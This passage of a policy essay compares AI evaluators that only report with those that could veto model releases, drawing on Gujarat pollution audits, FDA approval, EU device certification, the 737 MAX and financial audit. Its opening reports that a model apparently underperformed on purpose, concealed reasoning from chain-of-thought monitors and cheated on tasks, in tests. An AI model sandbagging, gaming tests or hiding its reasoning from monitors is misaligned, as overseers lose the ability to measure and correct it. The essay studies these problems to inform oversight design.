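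Another of OpenAI's findings makes any good result harder to interpret. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught.

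In June, METR had found Sol's obvious cheating partly reassuring, since a developer that catches small faults would probably catch larger ones. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if a later model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Astra showed fewer faults in OpenAI's tests and was harder to monitor. But it may simply be better behaved, since OpenAI's evidence of concealment comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to conceal things. METR thinks that no traditional pre-release test can distinguish better behavior from better concealment, and that doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

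A model that hides its abilities can affect a release decision much as restricted access does. In the earlier example, a clean result from a test with full access lowered the probability of serious harm from 3% to 0.6%, below both the developer's threshold of 5% and the evaluator's of 2%. If a dangerous model can hide its abilities in two out of three of the cases where the test would have caught it, a clean result lowers the probability only to 2.2%. The developer would still release the model, but the evaluator would block it. The developer can resolve doubt caused by restricted access by giving the evaluator full access, but it has no such quick remedy when the model itself causes the doubt.

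### If the evaluators had been able to say no

None of these evaluators had to approve or reject a release, so their reports are only a rough guide to what they would have done with a veto. METR would probably have allowed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, since it believed the model fell short of the Critical threshold.

UK AISI's decision would have depended on the rule it applied. A rule requiring OpenAI to fix every universal jailbreak that testers had reported would have allowed Sol to go on sale on 9 July, as it did. A rule requiring one full round of testing without a universal jailbreak would have kept Sol in limited preview that day, and possibly for a long time afterwards. Fable 5 would have met this stricter rule in June, since nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it. But the government took Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks over a narrow jailbreak, while OpenAI made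 Sol generally available.

The two cases differ in ways that make the contrast less arbitrary than it looks. OpenAI let UK AISI see the exact wording of its policies and the reasoning of its monitoring system, which real attackers can't see, so the institute had an easier job than an attacker would. The model behind Fable 5 was also better at hacking, at least in Anthropic's view, so a failure of its safeguards could have done more harm. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. A rule based only on counting jailbreaks would not account for either difference.

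METR's evaluation of Sol would have been the hardest to turn into a release decision. Because METR was an adviser, it could publish three estimates and explain why it trusted none of them. If it had held a veto, it would have had to either approve a model it couldn't measure or block one that it believed was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

Blocking Sol until it could be measured would have given OpenAI a strong reason to eliminate the cheating. OpenAI would probably have responded with more training, and METR fears that a model trained not to cheat may learn to cheat where nobody can see it.

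## What other industries show about inspectors who decide and inspectors who report

No evaluator had a veto over the AI releases of 2025 and 2026, so those releases provide no evidence of how evaluator control works in practice. Other industries have decades of experience with it. Some of their inspectors decide whether a product may be sold, and others only report what they find. The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed who chose and paid the inspectors but not who made the decision. We can only infer how any of this applies to AI.

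### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state regulator. Under the usual system, each plant hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to an alternative system.

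In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned more.

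To see how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers had the colleges re-check some of its plants too. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for fine particles, an air pollutant, but only 41% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it would cost to take the samples, so some auditors probably invented their readings.

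The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants that weren't paying them. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The old system's rules already included many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI evaluators. Auditors needed a licence, which the regulator could withdraw for false reporting, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. False reporting was still widespread while the plants chose and paid the auditors and hardly anyone checked the readings.

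Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers also warn that the benefits could fade if the re-checkers began colluding with the auditors. The regulator was convinced enough to change its rules, and approved the changes in 2012, according to 3ie, which funds impact evaluations and supported the study. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* confirms that the changes include random assignment and double-checking.

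### Why honest reports reduced pollution

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The size of the reduction is somewhat uncertain, since it shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of plants within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters.

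The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Honest audits therefore mattered most to the plants furthest over the limit, which were the most likely to be punished.

The auditors never had the power to close a plant, but they reported to a regulator that did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reporting can work without giving inspectors control, as long as the reports go to someone with the power to act. Paying AI evaluators from a central pool would probably lead them to report more honestly, but the Gujarat results give little reason to expect that a developer would act on a report it could safely ignore.

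### Where the decision lies in other fields

| Field | Who examines the product | Who decides | Who chooses the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs in the United States | Government agency, using the company's trials | The agency | The law |
| Clinical trials in progress | Data monitoring committee | The trial's sponsor | Usually the sponsor |
| High-risk medical devices in Europe | Private "notified body" | The notified body | The manufacturer |
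| Airliners in the United States | Government agency and the manufacturer's own staff | The agency | The law, but the manufacturer employs the staff |
| Frontier AI models | Developer's staff and outside evaluators | The developer | Usually the developer |

The fields differ in many other ways, so a better record in one of them doesn't prove that its arrangement is better.

### Drug approval and the cost of caution

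The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has close to full evaluator control. A company runs the trials, the agency reviews the results, and the company can't sell the drug without approval. The classic success was blocking thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it in 1960 and 1961 because she found the safety evidence inadequate. Her refusal blocked general sale but not the samples that the company gave to doctors for trial use. Only 17 affected children were born in the United States, some of them to women who had taken those samples.

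Refusals and delays also harm patients who would have benefited. Economists have measured some of this harm by studying a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees, hire more reviewers with the money and work to deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under this law and its renewal was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs that the agency approved under the faster system and later withdrew at 56,000 years at most. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit is two and a half times that upper limit. The benefit is an economic value converted into years of life, though, not a count of patients who survived.

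The FDA can also be too cautious about one disease and too lenient about another. By convention, a trial must give a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated what that chance should be to minimise the total harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting good ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. An AI evaluator that applied one standard of proof to every danger would likewise be too cautious about some dangers and too lenient about others.

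These estimates support faster drug approval more strongly than faster AI releases. The people a new drug might harm are mostly the patients who hope to benefit from it, and a regulator can withdraw a bad drug before it reaches everyone. Neither is true of an AI model whose weights are public. But the drug evidence shows that an evaluator with a veto can do serious harm by being slow, and that this harm is hard to see without such research.

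### Committees that advise on clinical trials

Clinical trials provide a purer example of reporting. While a large trial is running, the sponsor (the company or institute responsible for it) usually doesn't know which treatment is doing better. A data monitoring committee of outside experts periodically reviews the results and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, but the sponsor can decline the advice.

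In 2004 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was sponsoring a trial of oestrogen in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. After nearly seven years, the women taking oestrogen were having about 12 extra strokes a year per 10,000 women, and the drug wasn't preventing heart disease as researchers had hoped. The committee monitoring the trial was divided about whether to stop, but the NIH stopped the treatment. A sponsor that keeps the decision can therefore be more cautious than its advisers.

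A commercial sponsor can have opposing interests. Orexigen, which made a weight-loss drug, sponsored a trial of 8,910 patients to check that the drug didn't cause heart attacks or strokes. When a quarter of the expected events had occurred, patients on the drug appeared to have had 41% fewer of them than patients on a placebo. This result was supposed to stay confidential, but Orexigen made it public in 2015. By the time half the expected events had occurred, the apparent reduction had shrunk to 12%, which could easily have been chance. The disclosure led to the trial's early end, and Nissen, Wolski and colleagues reported both results in 2016.

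The committee's job was to protect the trial, but it couldn't stop the sponsor from publicising a flattering result. An AI evaluator that gives a developer early findings has a similar problem if the developer can publish the reassuring ones.

Monitoring committees still have more influence than their formal powers give them, because the sponsor normally can't see the results they are judging. A sponsor that rejected a recommendation to stop would be overruling people who knew more than it did, and would have to explain this to regulators and patients. An AI developer tests its own model, so it can more easily decide that the evaluator is wrong. Developers could copy this arrangement by leaving some tests entirely to outsiders, but they would then have to wait for the results before fixing the model.

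### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

Before a manufacturer can sell a high-risk medical device in the European Union, it needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a government has authorised to check devices. The notified body can veto the sale by refusing the certificate. But the manufacturer chooses which notified body to use and pays its fees, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors.

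The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) held such a certificate for its silicone breast implants from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. For years, PIP filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. In its 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the EU's Court of Justice recorded that TÜV had visited PIP eight times in about ten years, always with advance notice, and had never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. An expert group for the British health department concluded in 2012 that PIP implants were about two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no evidence that the gel posed a long-term risk to health.

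PIP's deception of TÜV shows that a veto is of little use to an inspector who examines only what the manufacturer chooses to present. Because TÜV was deceived, the case isn't evidence that it was lenient to keep a client. An AI developer could similarly deceive an evaluator by submitting one version of a model for approval and releasing another.

In broader comparisons, the European system also has a worse safety record than the American one, in which the FDA approves high-risk devices itself. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) followed 309 devices in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes for Medical Devices*. Of those that reached the European market first, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those that reached the American market first. The *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*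 (2025) repeats the finding that devices approved first in Europe carry a higher risk.

The FDA's stricter checks may explain part of the gap, but manufacturers may also choose to launch their riskier devices in Europe. The two systems required different evidence, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who chose and paid the examiner.

American patients waited longer than Europeans for new devices. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) covers 27 heart and blood-vessel devices that had recently gained European certification. US authorisation came three to seven years after Europe's, and only seven of the 27 had it by the time of the study. The delay protected patients from devices that didn't work, but it also kept them waiting years for those that did.

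European patients also found it hard to learn why a notified body had approved a device. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (2012), a systematic review, describes how researchers asked the manufacturers of 192 devices withdrawn or recalled in Britain for information, including the clinical evidence behind each approval and the name of the body that had granted it. Four manufacturers, or 2%, provided the data. In an email that the scoping review quotes, one notified body described itself as "working on behalf of the manufacturer" and called the clinical data commercially sensitive. An AI evaluator that had a veto but owed its client confidentiality could also make it hard for the public to learn why it had approved a release.

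### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the final say on whether an airliner is safe to fly. It has never had enough engineers to check everything itself. It has delegated some of the work since the 1950s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers*. Today, employees of the manufacturer carry out checks on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries.

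The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff didn't know about the change.

By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work on the 737 Max to Boeing, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The audit, published in 2021 by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the delegation system didn't ensure that the Boeing employees doing the FAA's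 work were independent enough. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that managers had not listened to engineers with specialist knowledge.

The FAA had formal authority over the decision, but Boeing had much of the real authority because the FAA relied on Boeing's account of its own plane. An AI evaluator with a veto would be in a similar position if the developer ran most of the tests and supplied the analysis.

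Investigators disagree about how much to blame delegation. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed Boeing's design and management. It also accused the FAA of grossly insufficient oversight, which it attributed to regulatory capture. A committee of experts that reviewed certification for the Department of Transportation (2020) recommended keeping the delegation system. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and recommended fourteen improvements to certification and oversight but did not ask the FAA to take back all the work.

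On balance, the evidence counts more against delegation without close supervision than against delegation itself. The FAA can't hire enough engineers to repeat all of Boeing's work, just as an AI evaluator with a few dozen staff couldn't repeat all of OpenAI's. Both have to choose which parts to examine themselves. MCAS was an obvious part to examine because it was new to the 737 and could move the plane's controls without the pilot, but the FAA could recognise its importance only if Boeing described it accurately.

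In 2019 the FAA took back Boeing's right to issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2025 it began to return part of that right. This resembles the economists' models in which an agent earns and loses authority over time, except that Boeing lost it only after two crashes. For an AI model that could cause a catastrophe, withdrawing the developer's authority only after such clear evidence would be too late.

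### Who checks the financial auditors

A financial auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Publicly traded American companies must file audited accounts, so an auditor that refuses to sign can cause them serious trouble. But the auditor doesn't run the company or decide whether investors may buy its shares.

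The energy company Enron's collapse in 2001 exposed the weakness of letting companies choose and pay their auditors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that many people think those fees and the fear of losing Enron as a client contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and can punish them, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

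One study that Raji and colleagues cite found that auditors whose work the board could inspect did better audits than those, mostly foreign, whose work it couldn't. Even so, in 46% of the audits the board reviewed in 2023, its staff found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That figure overstates the general failure rate, because the board picks many audits for review because they are riskier.

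Raji and colleagues report that car owners who can choose their own inspectors pick lenient ones. They also cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 factory audits, which found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before. Changing inspectors regularly should help with the second problem, but the evidence is mixed, since a new inspector needs time to learn how the company works. If an AI developer had to change evaluators every two years, each new evaluator would need months to learn the developer's models and systems.

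Raji and colleagues recommend an oversight board for AI auditors, with the power to set standards, discipline auditors and decide whether they may sell other services to the companies they audit. They wrote before outside testing of frontier models was common, and mostly about harms such as biased hiring software, but the proposal doesn't depend on the type of harm. The board could oversee both evaluators that only report and evaluators that can veto a release.

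### Which lessons carry over to AI

Re-checking is probably the easiest of these ideas to apply to AI, because a second evaluator can test exactly the same model as the first. In Gujarat, a plant's pollution could change between the audit and the re-check. A developer could have a second evaluator repeat a sample of the tests without giving up any control over release.

Re-checks might have to be more frequent than in Gujarat, because AI evaluators have so few clients. Suppose an evaluator would lose one client by reporting honestly, and all its clients if a re-check exposed a false report. A Gujarat audit team could have up to 15 plants. With a 20% chance of a re-check, a team with 15 plants would lose three on average by filing a false report, so it would do better to be honest. An AI evaluator with four developers as clients would lose only 0.8 of a client on average, so it would do better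 to lie unless someone re-checked more than a quarter of its reports.

Random assignment of auditors is harder to transfer to AI for the same reason. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in Gujarat, and any of them could measure the pollutants. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model for scheming or advanced hacking, and they aren't interchangeable.

The lack of settled test standards is a bigger obstacle. Gujarat's legal limit for fine particles is 150 milligrams per cubic metre of gas, and two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar readings. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating. A bonus for accuracy requires a correct answer to check the evaluator's report against. AI testing has one for narrow questions, such as whether a particular jailbreak works, but not for an overall judgment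 of catastrophic risk. Paying evaluators to agree with a second evaluator on that judgment might only encourage both to give the conventional answer.

Agreed criteria matter more when an evaluator can block a release than when it only reports. The FDA can defend a refusal by citing a trial that missed a target the company had accepted in advance. An AI evaluator that blocked a release on a contested judgment would have a weaker defense, and the developer could more plausibly call the decision arbitrary.

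AI models also change much faster than drugs or planes. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX about five years before the FAA approved it, and the FDA's target for a standard drug review is ten months. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol. If reviewing a model took as long as an FDA drug review, its successors would be ready before the review ended, and the delays Wild and colleagues found for heart devices would span several generations of models. An evaluator with a veto would therefore need to finish its reviews within weeks, with fewer of the long follow-up studies that make drug regulators' decisions reliable.

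Liability gives companies in older industries a reason to be careful even when an inspector misses something. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Inspectors can be liable too. The EU's court held that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but must act if they have evidence that a device may not meet the rules. In 2021 a French appeal court found one of these bodies, TÜV Rheinland, negligent. Courts have barely begun to settle what an AI developer owes to strangers when someone else uses its model to harm them, or what an evaluator would owe them if it had approved the release.

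## Arrangements between full evaluator control and reporting

A data monitoring committee can advise a drug trial's sponsor to end the trial, while the FDA can keep the finished drug off the market. AI evaluators could have powers between these two, such as requiring a developer to explain its decision publicly, taking a warning to a regulator, or blocking only certain kinds of release. The table shows a typical form of each of five designs, ordered from the most developer freedom to full government approval.

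| Design | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | What it may see | Whom it tells | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | The developer | What its contract allows | The developer and the public | The developer |
| Reporting to the board or a regulator | The developer or the regulator | What its contract or the law allows | Management, and the board or regulator | The board, or a regulator with legal power |
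| Thresholds agreed before testing | One developer, or several together | Whatever the agreed tests require | Everyone in the agreement | The developer, bound by the agreement |
| Limited veto | The developer or a government | Enough to justify a refusal | The developer, and the public if it refuses | The evaluator, for the releases its veto covers |
| Government approval | The government, from taxes or fees | Whatever the law requires | The agency | The agency |

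The columns can vary independently. European device makers choose and pay the bodies that can veto their products, and a government could appoint and pay an evaluator that only reports.

### Publishing the reasons for a release

Under the mildest design, a developer can release a model against the evaluator's advice, but it must publish the warning and its reasons for going ahead. This discourages overrides. In the earlier example, a developer that gains 1 from a safe release and loses 19 from a harmful one releases any model with a risk below 5%. If the lost customers and political trouble from publicly overriding a warning are equivalent to a loss of 0.2, it will override only when the risk is below 4%. If they are equivalent to a loss of 0.6, its threshold falls to 2%, the same as the evaluator's, and the duty to publish works as well as a veto.

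The cost depends on people taking the warnings seriously. An evaluator that warned about every model would soon embarrass nobody.

American state laws require disclosure, which is only part of this design. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already make developers publish a safety framework and system cards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), counts Illinois' SB 315 among these transparency laws in an essay with the same title. He supported the laws so that the public could see developers' safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Disclosure doesn't by itself stop a release. Anthropic's proposed law would also make each developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. The proposal would match this design if the developer had to answer that review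 before launching.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. They explain in the report why they consider the risks acceptable and include any reports from outside evaluators, whom the developer normally chooses and pays. The public gets at most a summary, so developers face much more pressure from the Commission than from customers or the press.

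### Reporting to the board or a regulator

An evaluator that reports only to executives relies on them to pass on bad news. If it also reports to the board, the directors can overrule the executives. But directors have duties to the company, so their view of the risks will probably be closer to the company's than to the public's. Reporting to a regulator can change whose interests count, if the regulator can act. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution mostly at the plants the regulator was most likely to punish.

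The EU's AI Act gives a regulator that kind of power. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

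The Commission can intervene, but developers don't need its permission to launch. This power works best against a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The maximum fine for a large company equals about eleven days of sales. That might not deter a developer that expected to earn far more by keeping a model on the market, though defying the Commission would also hurt it politically.

The Commission also needs to know when to intervene. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access to models, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control. It thinks this could undermine the EU's act and code as well as the laws in California and New York.

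### Thresholds agreed before testing

The developer and the evaluator can also agree in advance on which tests to run, how to score them and which results will stop a release, so that neither can later adjust the standard to fit the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they would have had to decide beforehand how to count cheating, a choice that changed METR's estimate from 11 hours to more than 270.

A fixed number can still be meaningless if the test was poor. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers also publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests. A developer would have to argue, for example, that it had considered every important way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one, and that the testers had drawn out the model's full abilities. Outside experts would review the arguments. Development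 would stop if the results indicated danger or the justification was inadequate.

Under that rule, Sol couldn't have passed based on a number that METR distrusted. But Barnett and Thiergart think that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, especially for models that might cause harm on their own initiative. If regulators applied the rule strictly, it could halt frontier development.

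Several developers could adopt the same thresholds. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of such a scheme, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to pauses required by law. In one, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails.

Developers lose less by waiting if they all pause together. A developer that would publish a model's weights early to beat a rival may prefer to wait for more evidence if its rivals must wait too. But such agreements may break competition law. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei thinks coordination between companies would need an antitrust exemption from the US government.

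### Why a checklist can fail

Thresholds can also leave loopholes. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study when a regulator that sees only a model's outputs can deter all developers that break a requirement without deterring any that comply. In their scheme, the regulator charges developers a fee to enter the market and uses test results to set how much each may earn.

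Suppose a safe model passes a test 90% of the time, a dangerous one passes 20% of the time, and a developer can earn $1 billion if its model passes. (These numbers are invented.) A $300 million fee to take the test would deter a developer with a dangerous model, since it can expect to earn only $200 million. A developer with a safe model would still pay the fee, since it can expect to earn $900 million.

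Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind can work perfectly only if the patterns of results that fail the requirement form a closed, convex set. Convexity here means that a random mixture of two failing models must also fail, a condition that checklists often violate.

For example, a rule might require an AI service to refuse at least 60% of dangerous hacking requests and at least 60% of dangerous biology requests. One model refuses all the hacking requests but only 40% of the biology requests, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A developer that sends each request to one of the two at random will refuse 70% of each kind and pass, although it hasn't improved either model. The regulator can't exclude this service without also excluding a single model that refuses 70% of both, because their results look the same.

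An evaluator with access to the developer's systems could see that the service used two failing models. So whoever applies a checklist should probably have that access, even if the checklist mentions only test results.

The entry fee also works only if developers know whether their own models comply. A developer that wrongly believed its model was safe would pay the fee and release it. For catastrophic risks, incentives like these can't replace the power to stop a release.

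### A veto with limits

An evaluator's veto might cover only the publication of weights, or only models with strong hacking abilities. It could also require evidence of danger and expire after a fixed period, similar to the deadlines in Guo's cutoff rules.

American drug law shows how much a deadline can matter. According to *Certified Safe (2024)*, a proposal for licensing frontier AI, a 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. If an AI evaluator's silence by the deadline counted as approval, a developer could gain by handing over the model late or leaving out documents, so the review period should start only once the evaluator has everything it needs. If silence counted as refusal, the evaluator could block a release just by working slowly.

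A veto also affects what the developer tells the evaluator. Dessein found that the right to refuse a proposal can make the better-informed party less candid. On some questions the developer is better informed, and it might understate a danger to get its model approved.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed a weaker kind of veto. The state's attorney general would have authorised private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could have chosen whether to apply. Certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its model. A certifier could have withheld this protection by refusing certification, but it couldn't have stopped the release.

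The value of that protection depends on how much the developer expects to pay in damages. A developer that expects to pay very little can ignore the certifier. One that expects to pay a lot will want the certificate, but once it has one, it has less reason to look for dangers the certifier missed.

As introduced, AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report misconduct by auditors. These rules could support any of the five designs, since both a report and a veto depend on the auditor's honesty.

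### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the one-page accord did not set out how to conduct the reviews. The companies decide which evaluators to hire, what to show them and what to do about their findings, so the accord is at the reporting end of this range of arrangements.

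Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more. On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He also promised that they could publish without editorial control and that Anthropic would not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI.

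Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture appears not to meet.

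The right to publish took longer to settle. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking for the right to approve whole reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working with company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

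| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to limited redactions | None |
| Third | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Similar to the second level | METR |

METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. The architecture could matter for safety if a new one made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain kinds of information, but METR can publicly dispute the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. METR (2026) had earlier read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published its opinion of the redactions.

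Under this arrangement, Anthropic chose METR, which pays for its own work and takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks have still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR may tell the public about risks, incidents and the company's practices.

Neither METR's announced terms at Anthropic nor OpenAI's November agreements with its four assessors give the evaluators any say over releases. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can follow the company's deployment decisions, but that safety "remains our responsibility".

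An embedded evaluator can still influence a release if it learns about a danger early enough to warn people. This requires prompt publication and employees who feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up, which would limit what evaluators can learn from them whatever the reason for the dismissals.

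Access can also depend on the evaluators' persistence. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They told Reuters that they stood by their findings. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgment calls in writing and redacting the report. An evaluator with a legal right to the transcripts would have had less reason to worry about losing future invitations.

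In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei now proposes legislation covering embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and the overall pace of frontier development. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei offers these principles as a minimum. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate.

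### The case for government approval

Under approval regulation, a company can't sell a product until a regulator has decided that the evidence shows it is safe. In his June essay, Amodei proposes a version modelled on the FAA. Qualified third parties would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

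This proposal separates the evaluator from the decision-maker. The evaluator would report to a government with the power to stop a release, as Gujarat's auditors reported to their regulator. The government would also have to weigh the release's benefits against its risks, which many evaluators are poorly placed to do.

*Certified Safe* proposes a process that starts much earlier:

1. Before training a model above the computing threshold, the developer describes the model, the abilities it expects and its security measures. It can't begin until the regulator authorises the training.
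2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the regulator verifies the results. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator specifies where and how the developer may deploy it, and which safeguards must stay in place.

Starting oversight before training helps with internal use, which a veto over public release doesn't cover. *Certified Safe* still lists unauthorised internal deployment as one of the main challenges for its scheme, because a regulator may find it hard to detect.

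One argument for requiring approval is that the developer's threshold for release differs from the public's. The developer also knows more about its model than the public does, and needing approval gives it a reason to produce evidence. Frontier models are so expensive to train that there are few to examine.

*Certified Safe* also cites the FAA's record. American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad. Aviation is still very safe, but that is partly due to pilot training, maintenance and accident investigations. Aircraft engineers also know far more about what makes a plane safe than anyone knows about what makes a frontier model safe.

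### Regulating uses instead of models

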